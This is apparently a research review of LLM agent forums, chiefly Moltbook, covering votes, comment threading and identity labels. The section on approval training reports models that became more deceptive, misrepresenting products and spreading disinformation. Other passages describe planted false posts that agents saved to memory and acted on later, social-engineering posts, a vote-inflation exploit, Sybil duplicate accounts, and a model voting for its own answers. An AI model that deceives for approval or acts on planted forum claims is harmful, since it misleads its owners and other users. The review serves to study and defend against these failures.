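Newer evidence is more favourable to rewards. In *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024) used 11 million Reddit posts from four months to compare users who had received many upvotes or "gold", a paid award, with similar users in the same communities who had not. The rewarded users later posted 2% more per day, and their posts scored 57% higher. The higher scores may partly reflect a growing reputation, but rewarded users also had 2% fewer posts removed per day, which is harder to explain by reputation. Among users with a highly upvoted post, newcomers changed the most.

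### What agents post after a success

The largest study of rewards on Moltbook, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, merged ten public datasets into a record of 148,335 agents, about a million posts and 3.2 million comments from the site's first month. For each agent, the researchers found its highest-scoring post and calculated

r = posts after the highest-scoring post / all posts by that agent

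Feng and colleagues took a value above 0.5 as a sign that the reward had made the agent more active. Among the roughly 45,000 agents with positive karma, the average was about 60% for those with the most karma and about 35% for those near the middle, who had a karma of 5. They conclude that agents respond strongly to social rewards.

The same pattern could easily arise if votes had no effect. Suppose an agent's best post falls at a random place among its n posts. On average, (n − 1)/2 posts come after it, or (n − 1)/(2n) of the total. That is 33% for an agent with three posts and 45% for one with ten. Agents with little karma usually have few posts, so 35% is about what chance would produce.

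The 60% at the top is higher than chance would give, but r counts posts and ignores time. An agent that posts at a steady pace for 20 days and has its big success on day 8 has a ratio of 0.6. Many successes probably came early, because Moltbook was busiest soon after launch and some early scores were hugely inflated.

The study also found that agents drifted from their stated personas. For 9,214 agents with a proper profile description and at least three posts, the researchers measured how similar each agent's posts were in meaning to its description. Average similarity was 0.345 before the top post and 0.256 after it, and 71% of the agents moved away from their description.

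But another part of the study, which ignored votes, found that agents were drifting anyway, with the average similarity between their content and their descriptions falling from 0.509 after one day to 0.476 after seven. Automated commands for creating a token made up 57% of all posts in the data, and agents published 356,389 of them on February 9 alone. The comparison appears to have included these posts. If so, an agent that introduced itself in January and started posting token commands in February would seem to have abandoned its persona after a success. Unlike Cheng and colleagues' study, this one has no comparison group of similar authors whose similar posts did badly.

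In their study of socialisation on Moltbook, Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive windows of, for example, ten posts, and picked out the top 30% and bottom 30% by score in each window. They then measured whether the next window moved towards the successful posts and away from the unsuccessful ones:

NP = (change in distance from the bottom posts) − (change in distance from the top posts)

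If the next window is 0.05 closer to the top posts and 0.06 further from the bottom ones, NP is 0.11. For comparison, the researchers repeated the calculation after shuffling the scores within each window, which removes the link with votes but leaves any ordinary drift in place.

The real and shuffled results were nearly identical and centred on zero, both for what the posts meant and for how agents worded them. Most Moltbook posts get few votes or none, which weakens the test because the top and bottom posts in a window may hardly differ in score. The test also covers only agents that posted enough to fill two windows. It is still much better evidence than the before-and-after comparison, and it suggests that when agents drifted, they were not moving towards what had earned them votes. It did not examine whether votes make agents post more often.

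### How a score could reach a fixed model

A vote can affect an agent's next post only if the score appears in the text the agent reads, or if someone changes the agent in response. The vote itself doesn't alter the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training.

On Moltbook, many agents may rarely have seen their own scores. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the heartbeat checklist had no step for checking replies to an agent's own posts until a redesign around March 1, 2026. Before then, an agent that followed the checklist closely would have seen its own scores mainly when one of its posts happened to appear in the feed. The MoltNet data end on February 28, around the time of the redesign.

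An agent that does see its score also has to remember it. It could write a note such as "posts about consciousness do well" in its memory file and read the note before its next post. That works only if the agent's memory lasts between sessions, which is uncertain on Moltbook.

Owners can rewrite an agent's prompts in response to its scores. They can also change the forum without changing any agent, by switching off agents that nobody upvotes and keeping the popular ones running. The remaining posts would then increasingly resemble the ones that earned votes. This selection could also help explain why high-karma agents have so many posts after their best one, since their owners had the most reason to keep them running.

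A platform could keep scores from influencing agents directly by leaving them out of the data an agent fetches about its own posts. This would do little to stop scores from influencing owners, who can read the site themselves.

### When approval does change the weights

Votes would have a more lasting effect if someone used them to train a model. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

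For each item, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated readers, played by GPT-4o mini with different personas, commented on both and chose one. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the message most readers chose. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They compared trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items per task and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content.

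The table gives the results for text feedback. "Gain" is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the untrained one exceeds 50%. The other columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| Task and harm | Qwen gain | Qwen flagged | Llama gain | Llama flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
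| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.04 | 26.69% → 29.87% | 4.87 | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 7.51 | 1.60% → 1.86% | 2.43 | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. People preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

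The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. The 188.6% rise in disinformation it reports is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's disinformation fell after the same training. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. Qwen misrepresented products more often even though its pitches hardly sold better, so it is unclear whether readers were rewarding the dishonesty. Some of the increase may come from fine-tuning itself, and training a model on randomly chosen messages would show how much.

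Even so, the experiment shows that a model can become less honest when someone trains it on approval alone. Votes on a forum would have this effect only if somebody collected the posts and scores and trained a model on the highest-scoring posts. This is easy to do with Moltbook because researchers have already published large datasets of its posts and scores.

### Did Moltbook reward attacks?

Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts on Moltbook scored 309.3 on average, against 51.3 for normal posts, and that the four highest-scoring posts on the site were all social engineering. They conclude that the ranking system amplifies attacks. If this were right, it would be the clearest case of votes encouraging abuse among agents.

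But the scores are not a believable count of agents' opinions. The top post, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 points, about 27 times the number of agents in the data. The voting flaw that an agent had publicised on the site could explain such a total. It was a race condition, a fault in handling requests that arrive together. No post has more than 7,858 upvotes in the crawl by Zerhoudi and colleagues, which covers the same days and another month. Moltbook had presumably corrected the inflated scores or removed the posts by the time of that crawl.

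The published averages allow a rough check of how much the top four posts matter. The overall average score in Zhang and colleagues' data works out at about 61.9. Given averages of 309.3 for attack posts and 51.3 for normal posts, there must be about 5,600 attack posts, with about 1.74 million points between them. The top four posts alone have 2.77 million points, so at most two of them can be attack posts, and the others must be raising the average for normal posts.

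Here is what happens to the averages when the top four posts are removed, depending on how many of them the attack group contained:

| Top posts in the attack group | Average of other attack posts | Average of other normal posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 309 | 30 | about 10 |
| One | 180–205 | 35–36 | 5–6 |
| Two | 50–78 | 40–41 | 1.2–1.9 |

The first row is unlikely, because Zhang and colleagues use one of the four posts, "Awakening Code", as their example of a social engineering attack. The difference could still be anywhere from small to sixfold, depending on how a phrase matcher classified one more post.

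Removing four posts isn't enough either. The scores in this nine-day dataset total about 8.5 million, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 3.2 million upvotes on posts over 40 days, so many other scores must also have been inflated.

Comparing medians would help, since a few enormous scores barely affect them. A fairer test would match each attack post with a normal one of similar length and author karma from the same day and submolt, and leave out scores larger than the number of agents active that day. The easiest check may be to look up the same posts in the later crawl, since both datasets are public.

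The comment counts are a little more reliable than the scores, because the flaw concerned votes. Attack posts drew 8.0 comments on average, compared with 3.8 for normal posts. But a comment may be a warning or spam, so this is better evidence of attention than of approval. Inflated scores may well have brought the four top posts to many agents, but that would be a failure of vote security and wouldn't show that agents prefer attacks.

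Zerhoudi and colleagues make a related argument about the ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content. Together they received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes. But they published so much that, based on their estimated output, they averaged only about 0.3 upvotes per item, between the site's averages for comments (0.13) and posts (2.40). Most of their items probably received no upvotes, and very few were downvoted.

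### What a vote on Moltbook measures

Even an agent that learned from votes would get little feedback on Moltbook. In the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues, 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. Word count had a correlation of only 0.063 with upvotes, and including a link had an even weaker one. Length is a poor measure of quality, so these correlations can't show whether better posts get more upvotes. The lack of upvotes is stronger evidence that the system fails to sort good content from bad.

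Comments and upvotes have a correlation of 0.317, the strongest the researchers found for upvotes, so calling the two "completely decoupled", as they do, goes too far. Some posts are extreme exceptions, such as one listed with 99,463 comments and 2 upvotes. The researchers plausibly attribute the mismatch to the heartbeat checklist, which prompted agents to comment but had no step for upvoting until the March redesign. In the four days of data after that change, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell slightly.

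Karma is even less informative about what an agent has done. Its correlation with total activity is 0.050. The account with the most karma has about 235,000 points but only four posts. Those posts can't have earned that much if no post has more than 7,858 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues think such accounts received their karma from outside the normal system. Moltbook may instead have corrected inflated post scores without removing the resulting karma. A few accounts like this can distort an ordinary correlation, so a rank correlation would be more reliable.

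The paper reports a Gini coefficient for karma of 0.966 in the main text but 0.935 in a figure and the summary. The coefficient is 0 when every account has the same amount and approaches 1 when one account has everything, so both values show extreme inequality and the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. Upvotes on posts are also very concentrated. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

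Agents with high karma are more likely to get a response. Those with more than 1,000 karma got comments on 95.8% of their posts, compared with 40.4% for the site as a whole. Timing may explain some of that gap, because about 90% of all posts got a comment in the first days, when accounts also had the best chance of collecting inflated votes.

The human findings have therefore not clearly carried over to agents. Among people, the most harmful effect came from downvotes, which agents on Moltbook hardly ever cast. For upvotes, the best available test found no change in what agents write, though many agents on the site tested may never have seen their scores. A proper experiment would give agents' posts random votes, as Muchnik and colleagues did with human comments, and compare agents that can see and remember their scores with agents that can't.

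## Feeds and threads: what an agent reads and whom it answers

Agents on Moltbook commented more often than they voted. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected about 6.7 million comments, while the posts and comments in their data had about 4.0 million upvotes in total. Agents can use comments to challenge a scam or start a quarrel, and a malicious comment can reach any agent that opens the thread.

### What threads change among people

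A forum can list comments in chronological order or arrange them as a tree, with each reply under the comment it answers. In a long list, a reply may appear a hundred places below that comment, so the person it answers may never see it and other readers may not know what it refers to. A tree makes the reply easy to find and lets two people who disagree continue in their own branch while others discuss the post.

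Aragón, Gómez and Kaltenbrunner (2017), in *To Thread or Not to Thread*, measured what happened when the Spanish news site Menéame switched from a list to a tree in January 2015. They collected 5.4 million comments on 72,005 front-page stories from 2011 to 2015. Replies carried the number of the comment they answered both before and after the switch, so the researchers could reconstruct who had replied to whom. For each discussion they calculated reciprocity, the share of reply links between users that went both ways, and corrected it for chance:

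ρ = (r − a) / (1 − a)

In this formula, r is the raw share, and a is the number of reply links divided by the number possible. At the switch, ρ jumped by 0.019, or about two percentage points. It then rose about 0.004 a month faster than before, which adds up to more than twice the jump over a year. The study had no comparison site, so something else may have changed in 2015. But the researchers searched all five years of data for the most likely break in the trend and found it in the month of the switch.

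They also modelled where new comments go. In the model, the chance that a new comment answers an existing item j is proportional to

α × replies(j) + τ^age(j) + β × post(j) + κ × answer(j)

The first two terms give more weight to items that already have many replies and to recent items. The third applies only if j is the original post, and the fourth only if j is a reply to the person now commenting. All four parameters rose after the switch, but κ, the tendency to answer people who have answered you, rose by far the most.

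*Threading is Sticky* (Budak, Garrett and colleagues, 2017) found a different pattern at the Guardian, which introduced a simpler kind of thread in late 2012. Replies appeared only one level deep, under a top-level comment, and the site hid all but the first few. The data cover 1.25 million comments by 84,135 people in five sections of the newspaper. In the 50 days after the change, the share of comments that were replies grew by about one percentage point every four days. Once an initial wave of complaints had passed, newcomers also became slightly more likely to comment again within 30 days (about 24%, up from 22%).

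Yet reciprocity at the Guardian fell at once, from about 0.38 to 0.31. Budak and colleagues suspect that the cause was the layout, which hid some replies, whereas Menéame showed every comment by default. At the Guardian, a reply to a top-level comment with few answers was visible to everyone, but an answer to someone who had replied could be hidden. People who wanted readers therefore had a reason to start new exchanges and drop old ones.

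Threads had no measurable effect on civility at the Guardian. Moderators deleted about as many comments as before, and the levels of swearing and words in capitals didn't change. There was little room for improvement, since moderators were deleting only two or three comments in a hundred. The Menéame study didn't measure civility. Among people, threads can produce more replies, and whether those replies become exchanges seems to depend on the details of the layout. Neither study gives reason to expect that threads reduce abuse.

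### Flat threads and absent authors

Moltbook supports nested replies, but agents rarely use them. Of the 519,297 commented threads that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, 85.6% were flat (no comment received a reply), and only 0.5% went three or more levels deep. The poster never commented in 91.4% of the threads, whereas posters on Reddit take part in roughly 30–40% of their own threads. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) compares five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit and finds that 66.3% of the Reddit comments reply to another comment, compared with 6.4% on Moltbook. The gap is at least 43 percentage points in every pair of communities.

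The 85.6% figure is probably somewhat too high. Moltbook's interface did not return long comment threads in full, so the crawler missed some nested replies, although the researchers fetched 7,243 busy threads again to recover them. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) reports an average maximum depth of 1.38 in first-week data, so up to 38% of those threads had at least one nested reply.

Many threads are also flat because they are short. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions with 25 or more comments were entirely flat. These longer discussions were still shallow, with a median depth of three levels. Depth grew roughly as the 0.1 power of the number of comments, so a discussion with ten times as many comments was only about 26% deeper.

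The share of comments that reply to other comments varies less between datasets. It is 5% in *Interaction Theater* (2026) and 6.6% in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 11.25 million comments. In the larger dataset, though, more than half of the comments are on the few posts that spam bots flooded.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also describe agents as hijacking one another's threads. They defined a monologue as five or more comments by one agent in a thread, and found that monologues by other agents outnumbered those by the post's author 11.9 to 1 (58,747 to 4,954). Most of this gap comes from authors not commenting in their own threads. When authors did take part, they produced about 0.11 monologues per thread, roughly the same as the rate for other agents across all commented threads.

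Some monologues may come from agents that keep seeing the same post. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, by the security company Zenity's research group, Zenity Labs, reports that some posts stayed at the top of the "Hot" list for more than 17 days. When agents fetched the list on later visits, they commented on the same posts again. An agent without a lasting memory of the site wouldn't know that it had already commented.

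One simple explanation for the missing authors is that the heartbeat checklist had no step for checking replies until March. A person who opens a forum may notice a notification or a reply on the page, but an agent sees only the data it fetches. In terms of the Menéame model, the checklist favoured answering the post (β) and gave agents little chance to show any κ, though nobody has fitted the model to Moltbook.

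When agents replied to one another's comments, their replies were more closely related to what they were answering than their comments on posts were. *Interaction Theater* measured a vocabulary overlap of 0.095 between nested replies and their parent comments, compared with 0.024 between top-level comments and posts. Part of the difference may come from length, because a short comment can't share much of a long post's vocabulary. Still, the result suggests that agents can hold a conversation once they have a particular message to answer.

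The evidence that the checklist is the cause is incomplete. The March redesign made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. But the data cover only four days after the change, which would not have affected scripts that never read the checklist.

### Abuse in the comments

Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted 971,325 links from Moltbook. They found 80.2% of the links in comments, and 97.1% of those were in first-level comments, directly under a post. They interpret this as automated comment spam. But comments made up 84% of the items they collected, so the average comment contained slightly fewer links than the average post. In other crawls, well over 90% of comments are also first-level. The links' positions therefore mostly reflect how posts and comments are distributed on the site. Many of the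 links may also be harmless, since 48.4% pointed to clawhub.ai, a directory of OpenClaw skills, and another 10% to Moltbook itself.

The same researchers' labels for posts and comments are more informative. Only 19.9% of malicious comments were on malicious posts, while 61.0% of safe comments were on safe posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that commenters bring much of the abuse into otherwise harmless threads. That seems right in terms of volume, and it means that a platform that screens only posts would leave most malicious comments visible.

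Malicious comments seem to land on malicious posts more often than chance would predict. The malicious label covers 7.2% of all items, so if posts have about the same share, random placement would put only about 7% of malicious comments on malicious posts. The actual share was nearly three times that. The nearest-centroid method also probably mislabelled many posts and comments, which would lower the measured agreement.

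Hostility may also spread within a thread. Feng and colleagues had a language model label posts and comments as hostile if they openly attacked another agent. Under hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. After a hostile first comment, 25.9% of replies were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise.

Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but a divisive subject could produce the same pattern without any agent imitating another. A post attacking other agents over cryptocurrency spam, for instance, will attract agents with strong views on spam. To distinguish imitation from the effect of the subject, researchers would have to add a hostile comment to some randomly chosen threads and leave similar ones alone.

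Quarrels on Moltbook also tended to stop early. Most hostile comments got no reply, and the replies were mostly neutral. Posts on Moltbook and Reddit were about equally hostile, but comments were markedly more hostile on Reddit. Politer models may explain some of this. But agents that never check for replies can't keep an argument going, so a forum that gets its agents to converse may also get more fights.

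### What an agent keeps from a thread

Posts and comments enter an agent's context alongside its own instructions, and on OpenClaw they can keep influencing the agent after it leaves the forum. By default, the heartbeat runs in the same session as the agent's conversation with its owner, so a claim the agent read on a forum during a heartbeat can still be in its context when the owner asks a question. The owner usually doesn't see any of the forum visit. If the agent then saves notes to its memory file, the claim can reach later sessions with no reliable record of its source.

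In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on an isolated copy of Moltbook. Their five OpenClaw agents had different personas but all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The planted posts contained false information but no instructions. Each post recommended a software version with a known security flaw, a fictional financial service with a hidden weakness, or a nonexistent academic paper. After an agent visited the site, the researchers gave it a related task and checked whether it acted on the false claim.

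In the first experiment, either a moderator or an ordinary account wrote the post, and the comments below it either all agreed or included at least one that expressed doubt. When a moderator posted and every comment agreed, the post misled agents in about 47% of cases. Agents with the bold persona were misled most often, at 61%, and those with the sceptical persona least often, at 17%. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the author's status. A moderator's post lost much of its effect when someone expressed doubt, whereas an ordinary account's post remained quite persuasive when everyone agreed. Giving agents a web search tool reduced the average only to 44%, partly because they did not always use it.

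This is the most direct evidence on how a thread's contents affect the agents that read it, but it's unclear whether unanimous comments made the claim more convincing or a single doubtful comment made agents more cautious. A third condition with no comments would distinguish between these explanations. If the doubtful comment caused the difference, one honest objection could protect many later readers, provided they see it.

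The next two experiments tested whether the false claim carried over into a new session. Before the first session ended, the researchers asked the agent to save its notes. Their wording ranged from a casual hint to an explicit request to review the whole session. In one experiment, the agent had read only the planted post, which had a moderator as its author and unanimous comments. In the other, the planted post was one of 20 in a growing feed. The table gives the results without web search.

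| Request to save notes | Claim saved, one post | Misled later, one post | Claim saved, 20 posts | Misled later, 20 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Explicit review of the session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The row without a request is the control. Agents there had saved nothing and gave no misled answers in the new session, so the later errors came from the notes. Web search helped more here than in the first experiment, cutting the highest figure from 75.6% to 42.2%.

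The 20-post feed is closer to ordinary use, and its rates are much lower. The percentages appear to come from only 45 runs per row, which would make 17.8% eight runs, so the dip at "direct instruction" may be chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used one model and a version of OpenClaw from January 24, 2026. Developers later proposed removing uneventful heartbeat turns from the session record, which would address part of the problem. Newer or larger models may be harder to mislead, but this study did not measure by how much.

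A campaign on the real Moltbook suggests that posts there change how agents behave. Zenity Labs published posts containing a harmless link to its own website and recorded more than 1,600 visits in less than a week, from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. Other agents also republished variations of the posts.

Zenity Labs treats each address as an agent endpoint, but an agent can change its address, and several agents can share one. A curious person or an ordinary web crawler could also have followed the link. Nobody knows how many agents saw the posts, so the count can't give a success rate either. Opening a link is a much smaller step than running a command or handing over a password. The campaign does show that strangers' posts prompted visits from many machines, even though new posts dropped out of the busiest feed within minutes.

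### The missing experiment

Threads were not enough to give Moltbook the kind of exchanges that increased on Menéame. But Moltbook has always had threads, so its records can't show whether agents would have answered one another even less in a plain list. No study found so far has randomised threading among agents.

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the closest controlled work, varies which agents can influence each other. In its fact-checking experiments, groups arranged around one central agent decided quickly but depended heavily on that agent's competence. Groups with more evenly spread influence were more robust, although dense connections could help confident errors spread. Threading is different because it can rearrange the same participants and comments without changing anything else.

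A direct test could use many private copies of a forum like the one Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built. Agents in the same forum affect one another, so researchers should assign whole forums to conditions at random. Two features would vary independently:

- The forum returns comments either as a list in order of time or as a tree. Both versions contain the same information about which comment answers which.
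- The agents' checklist either includes a step for fetching replies to their own posts and comments or leaves it out.

If layout matters to agents as it did to people on Menéame, the tree should raise reciprocity even without the extra step. If agents mainly follow the checklist, the step should raise reciprocity in both layouts. The copies would need a mix of models, agents with lasting memory, and several weeks of activity for exchanges to develop. *ThreadBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares simulated discussions with real Reddit threads, could help check how closely the results resemble human conversation.

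The researchers would measure abuse by adding the same false claims and hostile comments to randomly chosen discussions in every copy, counting hostile replies, and testing in a later session which agents still believed the claims. Some of the false claims should get one honest warning, placed either directly under the post or deep in a branch. A tree might help whoever posted a claim find the warning and answer it, but hide it from agents that fetch only the top-level comments.

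## Anonymity, identity labels and duplicate accounts

In the experiment with planted posts, agents were most easily misled when every comment under a moderator's post agreed with it. One operator with a few accounts can write all of those comments. Whether other agents notice depends on what information the platform has about its accounts and how much of it the platform shows.

People often argue for or against "anonymity" as if it were a single thing. A platform can hide or reveal at least three facts separately:

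- **Who operates the account.** The platform may know this without telling other participants.
- **Which model writes the posts.** A label such as "Claude" or "Qwen" tells other agents this, provided it is true.
- **What the account did before.** Where registration is free, an operator can drop a name with a bad record and come back under a new one.

Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020) make similar distinctions for people in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*. In their terms, a name is traceable if it can be linked to the real person, and durable if it is hard to replace. They add connectedness, how far a name ties someone's comments to the rest of their life. A real name printed beside a comment is highly connected, while a nickname kept for ten years can be durable without being connected.

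### Real names and lasting nicknames among people

In July 2007, South Korea began requiring websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day to verify users' real names before letting them post. This made users traceable, but sites could still display nicknames. Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, searched a large political forum for 34 swear words. The share of posts containing one fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the law to 3.71% in the 60 days after. In the same period of 2006, it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. On a newspaper forum that already displayed real names, the share barely changed (4.66% to 4.71%).

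They also counted slanderous expressions, such as vulgar nicknames for politicians. The published share of posts containing them fell from 31.2% to 22.7%, but the paper's own counts give about 28% for the second figure.

It is unclear what the law changed for the forum's members, because most large Korean sites already checked identity numbers at sign-up and existing users had nothing further to do. Members may have been reacting to the publicity, or to the threat of up to three years in prison for online libel. Individual users' behaviour also changed less than the forum's as a whole. Of the users who had sworn in the month before the law, 31.7% swore again in the month after, compared with 30.2% in 2006. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from changes in who was posting and how much.

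The government's own assessment was less favourable. The journalism institute Poynter (2012) reports that the Korean Communications Commission found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, and that the country abandoned the policy soon afterwards. Hackers had also attacked Korean sites, presumably to steal the verified identities.

Evidence from China is just as mixed. Li and Hui studied 1.9 million posts on three forums from around the time a real-name rule was introduced in 2017, and found that piracy fell very briefly and then rose. But *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* studied two investment platforms and found that information improved on the platform that verified its users first.

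The Huffington Post changed the durability and connectedness of its commenters' identities at different times. Until December 2013, commenters could easily use several names. The site then made new users authenticate their accounts through Facebook, but still let them appear under a nickname. In June 2014, it moved its comments to Facebook, which showed people's Facebook names.

Moore and colleagues collected more than 45 million comments and scored them for cognitive complexity, a rough measure of argument based on long words and words such as "because" and "perhaps". The score rose by 0.24 among 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change. It fell after the switch to Facebook names.

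The rise is small. The score adds and subtracts ten standardised word counts, so its standard deviation across comments would be about 3.2 if the ten were unrelated. Moore and colleagues compare the rise with a gap of 0.32 between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament. There was no comparison site, and moderation may have changed at the same time. Complexity is also not a measure of abuse. But the number of people commenting fell sharply after the first change, and the researchers attribute the fall partly to the removal of fake accounts.

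For human users, the evidence for displaying real names is poor. There is some evidence for names that are hard to replace, and a little for telling users that the site can trace them.

### Why free names make newcomers suspect

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) uses a simple game to work out what happens when anyone can take a new name. In each round, participants meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. The table shows what one participant earns.

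| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Cheat | 2 | 0 |

Everyone can look up the past actions taken under each name. After every round, a fraction α of the participants leaves for good, and newcomers replace them.

If names are permanent, a mild punishment is enough. Everyone cooperates, except with a person who broke the rules in the last round. That person has to cooperate while the partner cheats, and is then back in good standing. Cheating gains 1 point now (2 instead of 1) and costs 2 points in the next round (−1 instead of 1), if the cheater is still there. It doesn't pay as long as

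2 × (1 − α) ≥ 1, which means α ≤ ½

If players can change names freely, a cheater can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. The community can prevent this only by treating new names about as badly as known cheaters. Newcomers then have to accept one bad round before anyone cooperates with them, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. Cheating and then returning under a new name again loses a player 2 points.

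Veterans cheat honest newcomers as well as dishonest ones. When a veteran cheats a newcomer, the two earn a total of 1 point instead of 2. If a tenth of participants are new in each round, 18% of meetings pair a veteran with a newcomer, and average earnings fall from 1 point to 0.91, assuming newcomers cooperate with one another.

A community could instead trust all newcomers and threaten to stop cooperating altogether if anyone ever cheats, but this works only in theory, because one mistake or one vandal would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with a small rate of mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than paying dues. They also describe an online support group for parents of premature babies, where a girl deceived members for months. The group then began checking that people were parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

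They discuss two solutions. One is an entry fee, which lets a community trust newcomers at once but shuts out people who can't afford it. The other is a certificate whose issuer guarantees that each person has only one pseudonym per community, with encryption keeping the pseudonym separate from the person's real name. Participants can then be accountable for past conduct without revealing who they are.

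This argument should apply fairly well to agents. It needs an operator who cares about future dealings and a platform that shows each name's record, and it doesn't rely on shame or an agent's own memory. But the game assumes that each player uses one name at a time, so that waiting out a bad round sets the player back. That assumption fails for agents, because an operator can register a thousand of them on the same day and have them all wait out the bad round at once.

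### Why nobody can simply exclude duplicates

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can always pose as many, except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions" about participants' resources and coordination.

A test based on computing power shows why. Suppose every account must solve a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for a minute. An operator with 100 computers can pass as 100 participants, so the test counts participants correctly only if they all own about the same hardware. It must also examine every account in the same minute, or a single computer could solve the puzzles one after another. Charging a scarce resource for each account therefore makes duplicates more expensive without excluding them. (A later section covers payments and deposits.)

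A central authority has difficulty ensuring that each participant gets only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers it reviewed either proposed certification or stated the problem without solving it. It also noted that Douceur gave no method for guaranteeing that each participant has only one identity. Moltbook's check on owners doesn't guarantee this either, since one person can have several email addresses and X accounts.

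It is unclear what a limit of one account each should mean for agents. A person may have good reasons to run several agents, such as one for work and one for a hobby. The platform needs to know that these agents share an operator, so that it doesn't count their opinions as independent.

### When agents can see one another's model

Labels that tell agents which model family each of them belongs to may make the agents cooperate less well. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families of open models, including Gemma, Qwen and GLM.

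The groups played two games. In the first, they had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In the second, they had to vote members out one by one until only a few remained. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. The whole group won or lost together, so no agent gained by favouring its own family.

In some runs, agents saw no labels, while in others they saw everyone's true family, family names shuffled so that every label was false, or colours such as teal and coral. To look for factions, the researchers linked agents that came to share each other's votes after a message, and used an algorithm to find clusters in this network. They measured how well the clusters matched the labels on a scale from about 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect match). In the runs without labels, they compared the clusters with the agents' true families.

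| What agents saw | Leader election | Voting members out |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

Groups split along the labels they saw, whether true or false, and colours had the same effect, so the agents were evidently not just recognising the writing style of related agents. People similarly favour members of their own group in "minimal group" experiments, even when researchers form the groups arbitrarily.

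The factions made groups less efficient and less successful. With true labels visible, groups generated 55% more tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) and took 30% more rounds on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Token use rose by 76–86% in the leader elections but by 14–37% in the other game. When groups elected a leader whose answer to a science question would count, labels added only 9–10% to token use, and the share of correct answers fell by about a tenth.

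The two games probably exaggerate the effect. An agent choosing a leader from equally suitable candidates has little other basis for the choice, so a shared label is an obvious one to use. In the second game, the number of survivors needed to win equalled the size of the smallest family, which made keeping one family a convenient plan. On the science questions, where agents had arguments to judge, factions still matched visible labels to some extent, but the match was weaker, at 0.17–0.40. The experiments also used only fairly small open models.

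Labelling answers with model names can also increase self-voting and ties. In the four-model voting experiment by Tian and colleagues, GPT-5 voted for its own answer 81.0% of the time when answers were labelled "agent1" or "agent2", and 88.4% when they were labelled with the models' names. Two of the other three models also voted for themselves more often when names were shown. Ties rose from 14.1% of questions (about 28) to 23.2% (about 46), and ties in which at least two models had voted for themselves rose from 22 to 43.

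GPT-5's answer also won more often, on 40.9% of questions instead of 29.8%. Its ability does not seem to justify this, since Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher on these questions when the four models answered alone. The voting was not impartial with the names hidden either, as GPT-5 still chose its own answer four times out of five. It may have rated its own reasoning as more convincing.

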